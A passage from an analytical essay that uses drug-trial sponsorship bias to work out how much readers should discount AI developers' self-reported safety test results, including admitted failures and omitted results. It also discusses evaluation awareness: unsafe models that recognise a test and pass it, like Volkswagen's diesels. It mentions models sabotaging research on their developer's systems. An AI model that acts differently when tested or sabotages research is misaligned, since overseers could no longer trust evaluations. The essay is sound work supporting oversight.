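When half of independent studies are favorable, p is 0.5 and s is 0.27. The developer would then report a pass for 92.7 percent of safe models (0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1) and 41.6 percent of unsafe ones (0.2 + 0.27 × 0.8). The likelihood ratio falls from 4.5 to about 2.2, which lowers the reader's belief that the model is safe from 82 percent to 69 percent.

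The result depends heavily on p, as the table shows.

| Who reports the result | Share of failures converted (s) | Safe models with a reported pass | Unsafe models with a reported pass | Likelihood ratio | Belief, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tester | 0 | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| Developer, p = 0.3 | 0.12 | 91% | 29% | 3.1 | 76% |
| Developer, p = 0.5 | 0.27 | 93% | 42% | 2.2 | 69% |
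| Developer, p = 0.7 | 0.63 | 96% | 70% | 1.4 | 58% |

The same risk ratio implies much more misreporting when most independent studies are favorable. If 70 of 100 independent studies are favorable, 89 of 100 sponsored ones are, so sponsors must have reported 19 of the 30 expected unfavorable results as favorable.

Other evidence on drugs gives a similar range. Journals presented 31 percent of the unsuccessful trials of older antidepressants as positive, and 13 percent of those of newer ones. The surveys comparing sponsored trials with others imply figures from about 5 percent in high-impact journals to 60 percent among the most cited trials. In the AI example, discounts of 5 and 60 percent would leave the reader at 79 and 59 percent, respectively.

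A discount of this size matters for a catastrophic harm, even if it looks small to a reader who is already confident. A reader who starts out 90 percent sure that a model is safe would be 97.6 percent sure after an independent pass, but 95.2 percent sure after the developer's own report, with s at 0.27. The remaining probability that the model is unsafe is then 4.8 percent instead of 2.4 percent, so the discount doubles the risk that the reader needs to plan for.

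A developer can partly make up for the discount by reporting more tests. Two reported passes, each with a ratio of 2.2, have a combined ratio of about 5, slightly higher than that of one independent pass. But the ratios can be multiplied this way only if the errors in the two reports are unrelated. A team that explains away one failure will probably do the same with the next, so in practice the second report adds less than the first.

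### What could make the discount wrong

The 1.27 figure is about whether drugs work, while the AI claims that matter most are about harm. Cochrane's figure for harms is too uncertain to use instead. At the upper end of its interval, 2.93, the formula can give an impossible result. If 50 of 100 independent studies were reassuring, more than 146 of 100 sponsored studies would have to be.

Some of the efficacy difference may also be real, because companies may fund trials of better drugs. If better drugs explained half of the extra 27 percent, s would be about 0.135 at p = 0.5, and the reader would end at 75 percent instead of 69. The uncertainty in Cochrane's figure has a smaller effect, with its interval of 1.17 to 1.37 giving a range of 73 to 65 percent.

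The formula also assumes that all bias comes from converting failures into passes. A developer could get the same favorable result by choosing an easier test and reporting it accurately. If 60 percent of unsafe models could pass the easier test, the likelihood ratio would be 90/60, or 1.5, and belief that the model is safe would reach only 60 percent, even with no misreporting. A reader who takes 13 points off for self-reporting but doesn't ask how hard the test was could still be far too trusting.

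In the extreme case, unsafe models pass as often as safe ones. The ratio is then 1, and the reader's belief that the model is safe stays at 50 percent no matter who reports the result. Volkswagen's diesels were close to this case. AI models could fall in between. If half of the unsafe models recognized the test and passed it as often as safe models, 55 percent of unsafe models would pass overall. An independently reported pass would then have a ratio of 1.6 instead of 4.5, and would raise the reader's belief only to 62 percent. Evaluation awareness could therefore weaken the evidence from a pass more than the developer's bias does.

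AI developers may not convert failures at the same rate as drug companies. They can rerun a test far more cheaply, which could make s higher, but thousands of outsiders can test the products they release, which could make it lower. The drug figure is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about a developer, but better evidence should quickly replace it.

### Three AI safety claims

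The discount should vary with the kind of claim, mostly because some claims are easier to check than others. The table uses the same invented test and starts each reader at 50 percent. The overall judgment doesn't come from a single test, so for that claim the table uses an assumed rate at which developers would make it.

| Claim | Developers of safe models who would make it | Developers of unsafe models who would make it | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterward |
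|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model passed a test that anyone can repeat | 91% | 24% | 3.8 | 79% |
| The model passed an internal test that no outsider can repeat | 93% | 42% | 2.2 | 69% |
| The overall risk is low | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 54% |

A repeatable test might be a public set of 100 harmful requests. A false report would be easy to expose, so the assumption in the table is that the developer converts only 5 percent of failures. Readers can then give the claim nearly full weight before anyone repeats the test. If someone repeats it and gets the same result on the released model, the discount for self-reporting disappears.

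But the reader has learned only about those 100 requests. If half of the unsafe models recognized the test, belief would be 61 percent for the repeatable result and 58 percent for the internal one. Being able to repeat the test would then add only 3 points, down from 10 when models couldn't recognize it. Publishing a test can also make it easier to recognize, since later models may learn it during training.

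An internal test might measure whether a model tries to sabotage research on the developer's own systems. Outsiders can't run it because they have no access to those systems, so the drug-based discount is a fair default. The discount should be smaller if an embedded assessor watched the test and read the failed runs, because the developer then has much less opportunity to report failures as successes. It should stay almost the same if the assessor saw only the final summary.

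The discount matters least for an overall judgment that risk is low, because that judgment is weak evidence even before the discount. A developer with a dangerous model might sincerely reach the same judgment. METR's reviewers doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If they are right, the two percentages in the table's last row are close together. The 80 percent is a guess, but the ratio could be well above 1 only if a developer with a dangerous model would often have reached a different conclusion.

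Judgments of this kind also tend to depend on several claims at once. If a conclusion requires five separate claims to be true and each has a 95 percent chance, the chance that all five hold is:

0.95⁵ = 0.77, or 77 percent

A reader may still have good reason to believe that the risk is low, such as independent evidence that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm. But the developer's judgment adds little to that confidence. Someone who was 90 percent sure before reading it would be about 91 percent sure afterward.

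### Admitted failures

A reported failure doesn't need the same discount. In the worked example, 80 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones fail the test, so a failure is eight times as likely if the model is unsafe. A developer that converts some failures into passes will report fewer of them, but this reduces both percentages in the same proportion:

0.8(1 − s) / 0.1(1 − s) = 8

When a developer admits a failure, s cancels out of the calculation. A reader who was 50 percent confident in the safety claim should drop to about 11 percent, whether the developer usually hides its failures or never does. Companies seldom invent bad news about their own safeguards, so readers can take such an admission at close to face value. They should be more skeptical of a warning that a model is dangerously capable, because it may also be good advertising.

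The calculation assumes that a developer is equally likely to hide any failure. If the developer admits small failures and hides serious ones, an admission still shows that something went wrong, but the true problem may be worse than the one reported.

An admission of failure is also evidence that the company is candid. If a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to be one that admits every failure or one that admits only a fifth and reports the rest as passes, an admission is five times as likely from the candid kind. The odds that the developer is candid therefore become 5 to 1. If it later reports that a different model passed the same invented test, that report would raise the reader's belief from 50 to 75 percent, compared with 64 percent without the earlier admission.

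An admitted failure should lower trust in the model while raising trust in the company's next report. Customers and journalists who treat every admission only as a scandal give developers a reason to stop making them. But a company that knows admissions raise trust could admit a few harmless failures to make its other reports more believable. An admission that hurts the company, for example by delaying a release, is harder to use this way.

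### Silence about a known test

Companies that don't want to publish a failure often leave it unreported rather than report it as a pass. For the older antidepressants, 61 percent of the unsuccessful trials never appeared in a journal, compared with one of the 38 successful ones. The next table applies those proportions to the invented AI test, assuming that readers know the developer ran it.

| What the developer publishes | If the model is safe | If the model is unsafe | Belief that it is safe, from even odds |
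|---|---|---|---|
| A pass | 91% | 44% | 67% |
| Nothing | 8% | 49% | 15% |
| A failure | 1% | 7% | 11% |

Leaving out the result of a known test is almost as bad a sign as admitting a failure, because a developer with a good result nearly always publishes it. Suppose a developer's last three system cards reported a test of whether the model helps users make weapons, and the fourth leaves it out. If the developer still ran the test and doesn't explain the omission, readers should assume that it probably went badly.

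The omission may be innocent, though. The developer may have stopped using the test because it became too easy, or the details may be dangerous to publish. If developers left out half of all results for reasons unrelated to the outcome, a missing result would lower belief only to 42 percent. A stated reason helps when an outsider can confirm it. If an assessor has seen the withheld result and can say whether it changes the conclusion, readers have much less need to guess.

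The absence of reported concerns is also much weaker evidence of safety when nobody had a duty to report them. Boeing's authorized representatives had no duty to tell the FAA about most of their concerns, so an FAA engineer who heard nothing from them could not conclude that they had none. The same applies to an AI company whose employees or contractors have no duty to report problems outside the company.

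Outsiders can't notice a missing result if they don't know the test took place, so a developer can avoid the penalty for withholding results by keeping its list of tests secret. A developer that announces its tests in advance gives up that protection. If it then reports every result, its safety claim deserves a smaller discount than a claim from a developer that reveals only the tests its model passed.
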